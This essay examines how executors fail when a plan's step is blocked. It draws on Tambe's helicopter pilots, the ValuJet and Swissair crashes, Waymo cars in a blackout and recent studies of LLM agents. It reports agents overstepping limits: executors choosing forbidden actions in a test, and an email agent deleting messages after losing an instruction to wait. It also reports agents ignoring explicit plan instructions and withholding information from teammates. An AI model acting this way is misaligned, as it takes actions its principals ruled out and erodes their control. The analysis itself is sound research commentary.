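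The handoff often kept the fact but lost its connection to the action it ruled out. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality. In a further test, executors chose forbidden actions 81.2% of the time. Adding the missing prerequisite to the handoff lowered this only to 73.4%, while also labelling it as a blocker brought it to zero. Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to put pressure on the finding and told the executor not to treat mere caveats as obstacles, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary office systems fail.

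Losses like these do not necessarily lower benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues compared runs in which the software compacted a model's history often with runs in which it did so rarely. Among the models that allowed a useful comparison, the two with the largest context windows scored about the same either way. They attribute this to the benchmarks, in which the goal is fixed and the agent's progress stays on disk. A test that counts finished tasks can miss a lost reason unless it includes an obstacle that makes the reason matter.

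### Plans as resources

Some researchers deny that a plan without its reasons is defective. Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) opens with Thomas Gladwin's comparison of European navigators, who chart a course and relate every move to it, and navigators from Truk, in the Pacific, who set out with a destination and respond to the conditions they meet. Suchman argues that people use plans as resources when deciding what to do, and that plans do not determine their actions.

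Agre and Chapman apply this view to software. They argue that no planner could specify real activity completely, and that one who tried would decide questions the executor can judge better on the spot. Writing a response for every possible situation is also impractical. Chapman, replying to Matthew Ginsberg in *AI Magazine*, reports Ginsberg's objection that such "universal plans" grow exponentially.

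If Agre and Chapman are right, leaving things out is normal and the executor needs to be good at interpretation. The subway directions support this, but they worked because the walkers could fill in the missing parts when they got there. The walkers could see the hill from the crossing, whereas a driver at a closed coast road cannot see that the firm lacks an inland permit. Agre and Chapman also do not report that any of the three walkers found the route blocked and had to choose another.

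A planner can safely leave out only what the executor will be able to discover on the spot. Many reasons can't be discovered that way, including facts the planner learned an hour ago that general knowledge wouldn't supply. Even the navigator from Truk, who manages without a charted course, has to know the destination.

### Naur and the limits of documents

Naur doubts that writing more would be enough. He argues that programmers build a "theory" of their program, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part of it, and respond sensibly to requests for changes. Naur argues that nobody can write this ability down in full, because it depends on seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. People recognise such similarities much as they recognise faces or tunes, without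 a list of criteria.

His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A wrote it, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B had the annotated program, written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. Yet in several major cases, group B made no use of facilities that were discussed at length in the documents, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Later programmers worked without group A's guidance, and after about ten years their additions had made that structure ineffective. Naur concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from its documents alone is "strictly impossible".

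The example supports a weaker conclusion. The documents did discuss the facilities, so group B's trouble was at least partly in finding or applying what group A had written. We also cannot tell from the case how much the documents helped, because there was no comparable group without them. Barn and Clark, who reappraise Naur's paper for modern software engineering, accept his view of programming and call for new tools to support it.

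An executor at a blocked step may also need much less than a whole theory. In the coastal example, the note "inland bridge too weak" would rule out the dangerous repair. In Liu's worlds, a designer could fit even the full set of rules into 300 characters, and every model scored at least 4.61 out of 5 with such a note. But Liu admitted a world only if a test model could succeed with its note, which excluded any world whose rules could not be put into a usable note. Several notes that contained every rule also failed this check until someone reworded them, which is closer to what Naur would expect.

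Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if people go on running it. By that standard, a language model's plan may already be dead when the executor starts, because the call that produced it has usually ended by then. Naur would advise a new team to discard the old program and solve the problem from scratch. Liu's fresh agents did not have to start over when they had the full record of earlier games, but each world had only five to eight facts to learn.

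## How an executor can fail when a step is blocked

When a step is blocked, the executor must be able to tell a safe repair from a dangerous one. A local repair is safe if it achieves the blocked step's purpose, preserves the conditions that later steps and other agents rely on, breaks no constraint, and stays within the executor's authority. The executor needs a different part of the plan's rationale to check each of these requirements, as in the example of the missing cellar key.

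| Test | What the executor has to know | In the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Restores what the step was for | Which effects of the step a later step or the goal uses | The key only had to open the door, so a spare key will do |
| Leaves other conditions intact | What later steps and other agents still need | A lodger keeps a bicycle there, so the door must still lock afterwards |
| Breaks no constraint | The conditions that must hold throughout | The neighbours' water must stay on, which rules out the stopcock in the street |
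| Stays within authority | Which decisions belong to somebody else | A tenant may ring the landlord but may not break down the door |

The notation for causal links makes the first two tests exact. Let *a* be the blocked step, and let the repair change the facts from S to S′. Then define

P = {p : ⟨a, p, w⟩ is a causal link},

K = {p : ⟨s, p, w⟩ is a causal link, with s before a and w after it}.

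P contains what the blocked step was supposed to provide. K contains what earlier steps, or the initial state, have already provided and later steps still need. If O is the set of facts that other agents rely on, the first two tests require P ∪ K ∪ O ⊆ S′. Constraints must hold in every state on the way from S to S′, and so must the facts in O if the other agents are working in the meantime. If a repair makes several steps unnecessary, *a* stands for all of them together.

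A full table of preconditions and effects supplies P and K, but not O, the constraints or the limits of the executor's authority.

### Carrying on regardless

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes software pilots that flew attack helicopters in a military training simulator. A company of up to eight flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts went ahead to check the battle position. After the scouts reported, the others flew forward, hid, came out to fire missiles, and eventually returned to base. Each pilot had its own hierarchy of actions and some hand-written coordination plans, such as one that made a scout report when it had finished.

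This was adequate for two or three pilots and a few enemy vehicles. As the teams grew and human pilots specified more complex missions, coordination broke down repeatedly in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. Tambe lists nine of the breakdowns.

In one case, only a scout reached the holding point, because crashes and enemy fire had destroyed all the other helicopters. The scout inspected the battle position anyway, then waited indefinitely for its company to move up. In another, every helicopter ran out of ammunition and the company failed to infer that its mission could not continue.

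The scout was still physically able to scout, but the step had become useless because the later step it served, the company's advance, could no longer happen. An executor will miss this if it checks only whether it can take the next step, or only whether the last one worked. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a more recent system that checks whether each action had its expected effects and replans if it did not. The scout's flight would have passed that check because the scout saw the battle position.

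### Waiting for an answer that does not come

Stopping is safe only if an answer will arrive before the situation gets worse. In another of Tambe's cases, a company sent a single scout ahead, and the scout crashed into a hillside. The rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. The coordination plan called for a message from the scout, but the waiting pilots had no way to tell when to stop expecting one.

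Waiting can cause trouble even when somebody is there to answer. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation first. By Waymo's count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. But so many of them asked for confirmation at once that a backlog delayed the replies, which added to the congestion. Mijares Torres reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025) that social media videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

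If requests arrive at a rate λ and staff answer them at a lower rate μ, the backlog after a time t is (λ − μ)t, and a car that asks then waits (λ − μ)t/μ. With invented figures of 30 requests and 20 answers a minute, a car that asks after ten minutes waits five minutes, and later cars wait even longer.

The rationale for letting a driverless car stop and request help presumably includes the assumption that few cars will do so at the same time. A single car at a junction cannot detect when that assumption is false. Including the assumption in the car's instructions would help only if the car also had data on the queue of requests.

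### Noticing too late

The initial orders for one of Tambe's missions did not assign anyone to scout. The commander could have corrected the mistake with a message before take-off. The company did not discover the mistake before reaching the holding point, where it waited indefinitely for a scout that did not exist.

An executor that checks each condition only when a step needs it will often discover that a condition has failed after the good alternatives are gone. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) treats checking as a sequence of decisions. Before each step, the agent chooses which preconditions of the current and later steps to check, then either continues the plan or abandons it for the best alternative still available.

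For a single condition and a reliable check, the choice reduces to a simple rule. Let q be the chance that the condition has already failed, v₁ the value of the alternative available now, v₂ the value of the alternative that will be left when the step comes up, and c the cost of checking. Checking now is worthwhile if

q(v₁ − v₂) > c.

Suppose the bulldozer's driver can call ahead to check whether the coast road is open, which takes two minutes. Going inland from the start adds 20 minutes, but turning back halfway adds 90. The call saves 70 minutes if the road is closed, so it is worth making when the chance of a closure is above 2/70, or about 3%.

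To apply the rule, the executor needs to know which conditions later steps depend on, and K contains that information. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) describes a monitor that computes a plan's causal links and uses them to detect opportunities, but replans only when the preconditions of the next actions do not hold. SIADEX, described in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), also checks whether the plan's causal structure is still consistent, which can reveal a broken link while there is still time to respond.

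### Keeping the wording and losing the purpose

In 1996, the maintenance contractor SabreTech was replacing old oxygen generators on airliners for ValuJet, an American airline. These canisters supply the passengers' masks in an emergency. Pulling on a mask removes a pin, and a spring-loaded mechanism then strikes a small explosive cap. This starts a chemical reaction that produces oxygen and heats the casing to around 500 °F (260 °C).

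The mechanics worked from a card with seven steps for removing a generator. The second step was: "If generator has not been expended, install shipping cap on firing pin" (accident investigators' report, posted online as FAA's *ValuJet592 Accident Report*, 2022). The cap stops the firing mechanism from setting off the generator by accident. No caps were available, but two mechanics still reported fitting them, according to the Deseret News article *Human errors may have led to jet crash*.

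Mechanics sign beside each step on such a card to show that it is complete. The signatures therefore made the job look finished and hid the obstacle, although the generators could still fire. The boxes later travelled as cargo on ValuJet Flight 592 with a shipping ticket that described the contents as "Oxy Cannisters" and "Empty". Fire broke out minutes after take-off, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades.

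A substitute part could have failed in a similar way. If a mechanic had found thin plastic caps of the right diameter, they would have matched the wording of the step but been useless unless they kept the mechanism from striking the explosive.

Using up the generators would have served the step's purpose without any caps. The aircraft manufacturer's manual explained how to do this: clamp the generator in a holder that cannot burn, clear away oil and other combustibles, pull the pin, and let the canister run and cool. A used-up generator cannot be set off, and the step no longer applies to it, because the step covers only generators that have "not been expended." The manual's eighth step, to store or dispose of the generator, referred to these instructions, but the card ended at the seventh step.

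The omission also hid much of the cap's purpose. Once the mechanics had removed a generator, the cap mattered mainly for handling, storage and transport. The card had no step for storage or transport, so a mechanic looking there for a later step that needed the cap would not have found one. The card's name for it, "shipping cap", was also less helpful than "safety cap", the name used in another chapter of the manual.

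Missing reasons explain only part of what happened. The card did warn that unused generators contained live ignition trains and could become extremely hot, and SabreTech had copies of the relevant chapters of the manual. The mechanics were also under pressure. According to *$10,000 Reward for Aircraft Mechanic*, on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, they had finished before a deadline and regarded the old generators as ready for disposal. One had noticed that the job was incomplete, but was assured that it would be sorted out "in stores".

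The investigators focused on missing steps and checks in their conclusions, which the FAA (2022) also posted. They thought the mechanics would more likely have used up the generators if the card had required it and included or referred to the instructions. An inspector's signature might also have led someone to notice the missing caps. Neither remedy required the mechanics to work out what the caps were for.

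### Helping one agent and harming the team

A repair that solves one agent's problem can create a problem for other agents. During the San Francisco power cut, some stationary robotaxis blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

Tambe's pilots had the same difficulty. One company commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of its company at the battle position. One pilot processed its orders before the others did and set off without them. Another destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid. This was helpful in itself, but the pilot told nobody, so the company was left with a false belief about the route and planned an unnecessary detour.

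At first, Tambe's group responded to each breakdown by adding another coordination plan. But they could write a plan only after a failure had occurred, and new failures kept appearing as the missions became more complex. Tambe traced the trouble to the way the pilots represented their work, because each pilot's hierarchy contained only its own activities. "Engage" involved the whole company and "mask" (hiding a helicopter) involved only one pilot, but nothing in the hierarchy marked the difference. The commander that flew home had no explicit record that the others shared the engagement.

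### Tambe's remedy

Tambe's replacement, STEAM, represents team activities explicitly and attaches duties to them. It draws on the theory of joint intentions developed by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. In that theory, a team Θ has a joint persistent goal, JPG(Θ, p, q), when three conditions hold:

- all the members mutually believe that p is not yet true;
- they mutually know that they all want p to become true;
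- until they mutually know that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each member either still pursues p or, having privately found that p is finished in one of these ways, is committed to making this known to the team.

The last condition is a duty to inform, which would have required the commander to tell its company, before leaving, that the engagement was over. The theory calls q an irrelevance clause because the team may drop p once all its members mutually believe that q is false, so q is the part of the formula closest to a recorded reason. If q is "enemy forces hold the valley", a pilot that finds the valley empty has something to report even though it could still carry out the attack.

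A STEAM message can also include facts that the next activity needs. A pilot that sees tanks on the route tells the team to stop following the flight plan and start evading, and adds the tanks' position and direction.

STEAM also records how members' roles combine. Waiting at the holding point requires both scouts and non-scouts, so losing either group makes it unachievable. An engagement can continue as long as some member can still fight. When a vital role is empty, the pilots look for someone capable of filling it, exclude anyone whose present duties are vital, announce the change, and drop the substitute's less important duties. The exclusion serves the second test of a safe repair because it prevents the team from leaving another vital role empty.

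With these additions, another group could take over as scout when the orders had not named one. When the only scout crashed, Tambe found that no repair was possible, but the company at least concluded that the mission had failed and went home.

Announcing everything would be expensive, so a pilot sends a message only if

τ · C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the chance that the others do not already know the fact, C_mt is the cost of the resulting miscoordination, and C_c is the cost of the message. In good visibility, pilots do not announce each point they pass on the route, but they do report tanks, because a misunderstanding about those could be disastrous.

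Tambe compared this rule with two cruder ones, using teams of four under six sets of conditions. Pilots that followed the rule completed the attack mission every time. Pilots that always communicated did too, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. Pilots that communicated only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions. In a separate transport mission, the near-silent team managed well with only one or two messages while events followed the plan, but not when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late at the meeting point.

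STEAM addressed all nine listed breakdowns, although Tambe left unreliable radio channels for future work. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the group already knew about those breakdowns when it built the system. The transport helicopters are better evidence, because the group reused all 283 of STEAM's rules for them and wrote no new ones for coordination. Expert human pilots also gave favourable assessments in about ten exercises. But Tambe did not test the old and new pilots against the same unforeseen obstacles.

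The results are also weak evidence about the effect of reasons alone, because STEAM changed the pilots' goals, duties, messages and repair procedures together, and two of the original breakdowns came mainly from lost messages. Programmers still had to specify which activities belonged to the team and what would make each one unachievable.

### People who get blamed either way

Human executors usually know much more about their work than Tambe's pilots did, but they have to answer for their choices. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes two ways they can go wrong. They can keep to a procedure that no longer fits and get blamed for being inflexible, or they can depart from it without complete knowledge of the situation, make things worse, and get blamed for breaking the rules.

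Dekker thinks organisations make this harder by assuming that safety comes from following procedures. He argues that studies that find deviations before accidents do not establish this, because deviations may be just as common before safe outcomes. Following the rules can also kill people. In the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949, the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed the standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

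His account of aircraft maintenance also helps explain the ValuJet signatures. Supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, but mechanics who often lack the right parts or enough time use it to mean that they got the job done anyway. A planner who reads the signatures as supervisors do will not learn that a step was impossible.

Dekker's main example is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 with 229 people on board. After the crew smelled burning and saw smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, put off the decision about fuel, and insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. Dekker uses the co-pilot as an example of adapting and the captain as an example of following rules. He took his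 description of the events from a 1999 newspaper article, which appeared before the investigators published their final report.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concludes in its *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* summary that the crew did not know a fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no fire detectors. The co-pilot's plan might have been the better one given what they knew, but the board calculated that they could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had started down when they made their first urgency call. Its findings therefore do not support the claim that the captain's caution caused the deaths.

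The checklist did rest on an unsuitable assumption, that the crew would have plenty of time. The investigators estimated that the applicable checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, during which an overheating component might start a fire (FAA, *Swissair findings*, 2022). The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed the smell. A note stating the assumption might have given the captain a reason to hurry, but he would still have had to suspect that time was short. The chief investigator, quoted in Steenblik's *Swissair 111* (2003), said that nothing in the pilots' training would have alerted them to a fire in those hidden areas.

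Swissair gave its crews separate checklists for smoke from the air conditioning and for smoke of unknown origin. The second required crews to shut off some electrical and air supplies, which made the aircraft harder to fly. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *SR 111 Investigation Report*, Swissair wanted to spare crews that disruption if they were completely certain that the smoke came from the air conditioning. The crew of Flight 111 at first wrongly attributed the smoke to the air conditioning, and knowing the airline's reasoning would not have corrected their diagnosis.

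Knowing the reasons might even have encouraged a harmful step. The encyclopedia article *Swissair Flight 111*, citing the official report, says that the crew cut power to the cabin as the unknown-origin checklist required. This also stopped fans in the ceiling, which allowed the fire to spread towards the cockpit. Cutting the power was a sensible way to isolate an electrical fault, so a pilot who understood the step's purpose would have had good reason to take it. The missing information was the fire's location and the effect on the fans. The crash therefore illustrates Dekker's dilemma well but is a poor example of damage caused by missing reasons.

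Dekker recommends that organisations find out why practice differs from procedure and train people to judge when and how to adapt. This skill requires an awareness of the larger goals and constraints, which overlaps with knowing the rationale, and judgment about local conditions. Demanding stricter obedience makes people wait for stronger evidence before they depart from a procedure, and they may not have time to get it. Giving them more freedom without the skill leads to more bad adaptations. Dekker admits that it is still unclear how to teach the skill.

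Planners may also not know why work is done a certain way. *A very temporary operating instruction* examines a change to British air traffic control procedures meant to reduce the risk of aircraft straying from their assigned flight levels. The change had unforeseen effects and revealed adaptations in controllers' everyday work that had been helping to keep flights safe. A planner who doesn't know about such adaptations can accidentally remove one while trying to improve the plan.

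## What language-model agents do when a plan goes wrong

A language-model agent may fail at a blocked step because it lacked the reason for the step, because it was too weak to carry out any repair, or because it did not follow the relevant instruction in its prompt. Writing down the reason helps only in the first case. Most recent studies record whether the agent finished the task or kept to the plan, so readers have to infer the cause of a failure from the design of each experiment.

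### Agents that drift from their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tests whether agents carry out plans they have just written. A model read a task, chose one of four ways of planning, and wrote a plan. The software then put the plan into the prompt of a ReAct loop, a common single-loop agent design, but nothing in the loop enforced it. The researchers tested this setup, which they call Plan+ReAct, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were household chores in a text simulator (ALFWorld), errands on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified).

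To score a run, a rule-based program removed any text from the plan that did not call for an action, then tried to match each remaining step to something the agent did. A run counted as preserving the plan only if every step that the program could score had a match, in the planned order. Extra actions did not count against the run, so if the plan was to take a mug from the countertop and clean it, the agent could search two countertops first. The program did not check whether the actions worked.

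| Benchmark | Runs that preserved the plan (range over three models) | DeepSeek's success with no plan | With the plan in the prompt | With the best plan-enforcing executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 58.0% |

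The researchers give a range of 22% to 45% for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. Their text gives a range of 65.6% to 69.1% for WebArena, which doesn't match their other WebArena figures.

Agents preserved long plans less often than short ones, partly because long plans have more steps that can go unmatched. If every step has the same chance of going unmatched, a preservation rate of r for plans of n steps becomes r^(m/n) for plans of m steps. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek preserved 36.7% of plans with four or five steps, which predicts about 23% for plans with six or seven. The actual rate was 21.4%, so the added steps are enough to explain the decline. Gemma's rate fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, far below the 36% predicted by the same calculation, so Gemma seems to have had extra trouble with longer plans.

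It is also hard to tell whether a run followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them slightly less than they agreed with each other.

The researchers then replaced the loop with four executors in which the software controls the order of work:

- the predefined executor follows a fixed plan;
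- the sequential executor carries out one step at a time and can revise the rest;
- the hierarchical executor hands subgoals to separate workers;
- the search executor tries up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the most promising result.

The researchers did not score these executors on keeping to the plan, because the software guaranteed that they would. The search executor scored 91.8% on ALFWorld, but it gets several attempts. Even when the ReAct loop had three attempts and the same judge, search led by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. With DeepSeek, the hierarchical executor reached 84.0% in a single attempt. When DeepSeek chose which executor to use, success was 72.1%, so it often chose badly.

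Missing reasons could explain the drift, even though the same model wrote the plan and acted on it. By default, the software did not return the model's earlier thinking to it, so by the time it acted, the model may have lost any reasons it had worked out while planning but left out of the plan. Restoring the thinking in some runs would have tested this, but the conditions the researchers compare do not differ in whether the thinking was returned.

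In one run, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. Its plan allowed for the tomato being in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there. It spent the rest of the 20 listed actions opening, closing and using the microwave, and never got to the garbage can. This failure looks like weak ability, because knowing why the tomato had to be hot would not have taught the agent how to use the microwave.

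The researchers also had a judge model rate each plan from 0 to 3 on criteria such as coverage of the goal, choice of tools and order of steps. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's plans for the ReAct loop averaged 2.84, but only 48% of the runs succeeded. Its plans for the search executor averaged 2.53, and 91% of those runs succeeded. Within each arrangement, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was never above 0.181. The criteria did not include whether a plan gave reasons for its steps, so these ratings cannot show whether reasons would have helped.

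### Trained habits and explicit instructions

Models also learn habits in training that can override a plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Plan to Action* using SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers analysed 21,120 runs on issues from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, under eight versions of the plan. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all older than those in the previous study.

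Their compliance score is the geometric mean of three fractions:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3).

PPC is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, POC is the share that appear in the right order, and PPF falls below 1 when the agent adds unplanned phases. An agent that only navigates and patches scores 0.5 on PPC, 0.5 on POC and 1 on PPF, or about 0.63 overall.

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan entirely, Devstral-small still mostly followed the four phases, but the two DeepSeek models often just navigated and patched. All four models resolved fewer issues without the plan, including those that had followed it poorly, which suggests that a plan can help even an agent that follows it poorly.

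In another version, the plan told the agent to patch the code straight after navigating and to write the reproduction test later. Devstral-small usually wrote the test before patching anyway. The study counts a new test as reproduction only if it comes before the first edit to the application's code. In the runs that fixed the issue, Devstral-small's average PPC was 0.99, which is possible only if it wrote such a test, against the plan's explicit instruction, in at least 94% of those runs.

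Unlike the email agent, which started deleting messages after a summary dropped the instruction to wait, Devstral-small had its instruction in its prompt. Liu and colleagues think that agents override an order of steps that fits less well with how they solve problems. Confirming a bug before changing the code is also sensible, and Devstral-small resolved somewhat fewer issues under the reordered plan. Giving a reason for the new order might have led it to comply, but none of the eight versions tests this.

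When the software repeated the standard plan every five steps, all four models resolved more issues. The reminders gave no new reasons for the steps, so they most likely helped because an instruction at the start of a long history loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it.

A plan with a missing phase was often worse than no plan. For DeepSeek-R1, though, much of the damage came from writing tool calls as plain text. The software could not run these, so the model could not make a repair, whatever it knew about the plan. This happened in 349 of 497 issues when the plan left out the reproduction phase, and in 413 when the plan only added a summary of the changes at the end.

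One group of failures does resemble what happens when an agent doesn't know the reason for a step. Liu and colleagues found these failures among the issues that agents fixed only without a plan. In these cases, an agent following the standard plan wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then kept changing the patch and failing the test. An agent that took passing the test as the goal would do this, but one that understood that the test was there to provide evidence about the bug might have begun to suspect the test.

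The evidence for this reading is thin. After Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation between runs, only 31 results across the four models showed a fix without the plan but no fix with it. They also warn that a model may have produced the correct patch without a test because it had seen the issue in training.

### Web agents that get stuck

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tried to separate bad planning from bad execution by giving agents good plans. They used 104 live-website tasks for which experts had marked the essential intermediate states. A model turned these states into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. The executor worked through the subgoals one at a time, and a judge model checked each result.

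Even with these plans, gpt-5-nano succeeded on only 36.4% of the tasks, claude-haiku-4.5 on 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 on 17.3%. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. Some of gpt-5-nano's mistakes support this. About 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open a link directly, the page did not exist 32% of the time. In about 10% of failures, it repeated the same action more than three times.

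Their conclusion assumes that the executor had the information it needed. But for the runs in which the agent could also search Google or open links directly, including those behind the 36.4%, the printed executor prompt contains only the current subgoal, the earlier actions and the page, not the user's overall request. This matters when a subgoal is ambiguous. One agent had to filter for the "Safety department" but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices. Knowing what the user wanted might have prevented this mistake, but so might reading the page more carefully.

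In another task, the user wanted the deals for Great Escape, a theme park run by Six Flags. One subgoal was to select that park on the company's website. The agent tried three times to choose it from a drop-down menu, clicking the menu between attempts, and failed each time. Selecting the park mattered only because the user wanted its deals, so opening the park's own page might also have worked. The agent's history included a search for Six Flags deals, so it had some evidence of the purpose, but it did not try the park's page in the printed excerpt.

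The prompt also included the rule "Your action should not be the same as last step's action." This was presumably meant to stop loops, but the agent looped without breaking the rule, because it clicked between each failed selection and the next. The prompt included no reason for the rule, and Aghzal and colleagues did not test whether adding one would have helped.

They also compared plans in ordinary sentences with plans in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for preconditions and effects. The PDDL plans worked almost as well as the human ones and better than those in ordinary sentences. The preconditions and effects, which are part of a step's rationale, may not explain this improvement, because the PDDL plans were also shorter, averaging 4.4 subgoals instead of 5.5. A model wrote the preconditions and effects after it had the plan and was told to make them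 consistent with it, so they are closer to a later justification than to a record of why the planner chose each step. In the runs with search and direct links, the printed prompts also include them for the judge that checks each subgoal but not for the executor.

The success rates are approximate. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts on completed tasks and agreed with 43. They also checked 50 verdicts on subgoals and agreed with 41.

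### What replanning adds

A plan may not need to include the planner's reasons if a failing executor can return the problem to the planner. Erdogan and colleagues measured the effect of replanning after every action by testing three versions of the executor on 165 web tasks.

| Executor | Success with a fixed plan | Success with replanning | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.63% | 44.24% | 14.61 |
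| Trained on the benchmark's examples | 42.42% | 48.48% | 6.06 |
| Also trained on generated examples | 43.63% | 53.94% | 10.31 |

The gain of 10.31 points amounts to 17 more tasks. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, so the exact size is uncertain. But replanning helped all three executors, the untrained one most.

However, the planner received new information about the page and extra training on examples of replanning at the same time. Erdogan and colleagues report that the executor with a fixed plan struggled mainly to interpret content the planner had not seen, such as a list of search results. The executor may have lacked the reasons for the plan's steps, which would have shown which result mattered, or it may have been poor at reading such lists. Replanning avoids both problems by giving the decision to the planner,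 so its success does not show which problem the executor had.

Training both models to write out their reasoning before each plan or action raised the success rate further, from 53.94% to 57.58%, a gain of six tasks. This again changed both roles at once, whereas a fair test of the handoff would have changed only whether the executor received the planner's reasoning.

Aghzal and colleagues allowed a single round of replanning after a failure. The planner received the old plan, the actions so far and a description of what had gone wrong, and first had to decide whether the old plan was salvageable. Success rose substantially for gpt-5-nano but only a little for gemini-flash-2.5. The revised plans were more executable but less similar to the human plans. For plans in PDDL, the share of human steps with no counterpart in the planner's plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of this increase may be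 due to the instruction to leave out completed steps if the planner kept the old plan.

Replanning does not always help. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, the sequential executor differs from the predefined one mainly in letting the agent revise the remaining steps. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the sequential executor did better in seven and the predefined one in five. Being able to revise helped all three models on ALFWorld, but on SWE-bench, Qwen succeeded on 30.3% of tasks with a fixed plan and only 23.9% with a revisable one. An agent that revises its plan may fail because it drops a step whose purpose it no longer remembers or because it misreads an error message, and the success rates do not distinguish these causes.

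### Information that agents withhold or ignore

Some researchers have instead read through failed runs and labelled what went wrong. The best-known set of labels is MAST, published by Cemri and colleagues in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has 14 failure modes and is based on 1,642 records of agent teams built with seven frameworks. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that most of the failures came from faults in specification and coordination, not from weak underlying models. An apparently earlier version of the study covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that this version found clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix the problems.

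Several MAST labels concern lost information. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for agent teams, defines *information withholding* as failing to share critical data and *ignored other agent's input* as disregarding what another agent contributed. A *conversation reset* restarts the dialogue and loses its context. Another label covers agents that proceed without asking for clarification.

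How often these failures occur depends heavily on the agents and tasks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports withholding in 0.8% of its own agents' runs, ignored input in 1.9%, resets in 2.2% and failure to ask in 6.8%. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), a judge model used the same taxonomy to classify conversations between much smaller models (4 to 8 billion parameters). It detected withholding in 18.5% of conversations under one condition and 18.7% under the other. Ignored input and failures to ask became rarer from one condition to the other, so agents can improve at using information without improving at sharing it.

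The label for withholding information covers both missing reasons and missing facts, such as the name of the field in which a document will arrive. Labelling a failed run also cannot show that the missing information would have prevented the failure, because an agent that never received a warning might have ignored it and failed anyway.

MAST may also fit some planner–executor teams poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues derived it from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its failures, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps a separate context. Withholding information also means something different when agents act for different people, since an agent may have a duty to keep its client's information private.

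### Testing whether a missing reason caused the failure

Tests with deliberate obstacles could show whether agents recover. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* cites two 2026 benchmarks on related questions: AdaPlanBench, which evaluates adaptive planning under constraints from the world and the user, and PEAR, which evaluates the robustness of planner–executor agents. But a recovery rate alone does not explain why the other runs failed. To find out, experimenters also have to vary what the executor knows.

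Tasks can be written in pairs that share the same written steps but differ in the reason behind them. Suppose a plan tells the executor to book the 9 o'clock train, but the train is full, and the executor can book either a coach at 9 or a train at 2. In one version, the planner chose the 9 o'clock train because the traveller has a meeting at noon, so only the coach will do. In the other, the planner chose it because the traveller gets sick on coaches and has no fixed arrival time, so only the later train will do. An executor without the reason must guess, and if it makes the same choice in both versions, it will be right exactly half the time.

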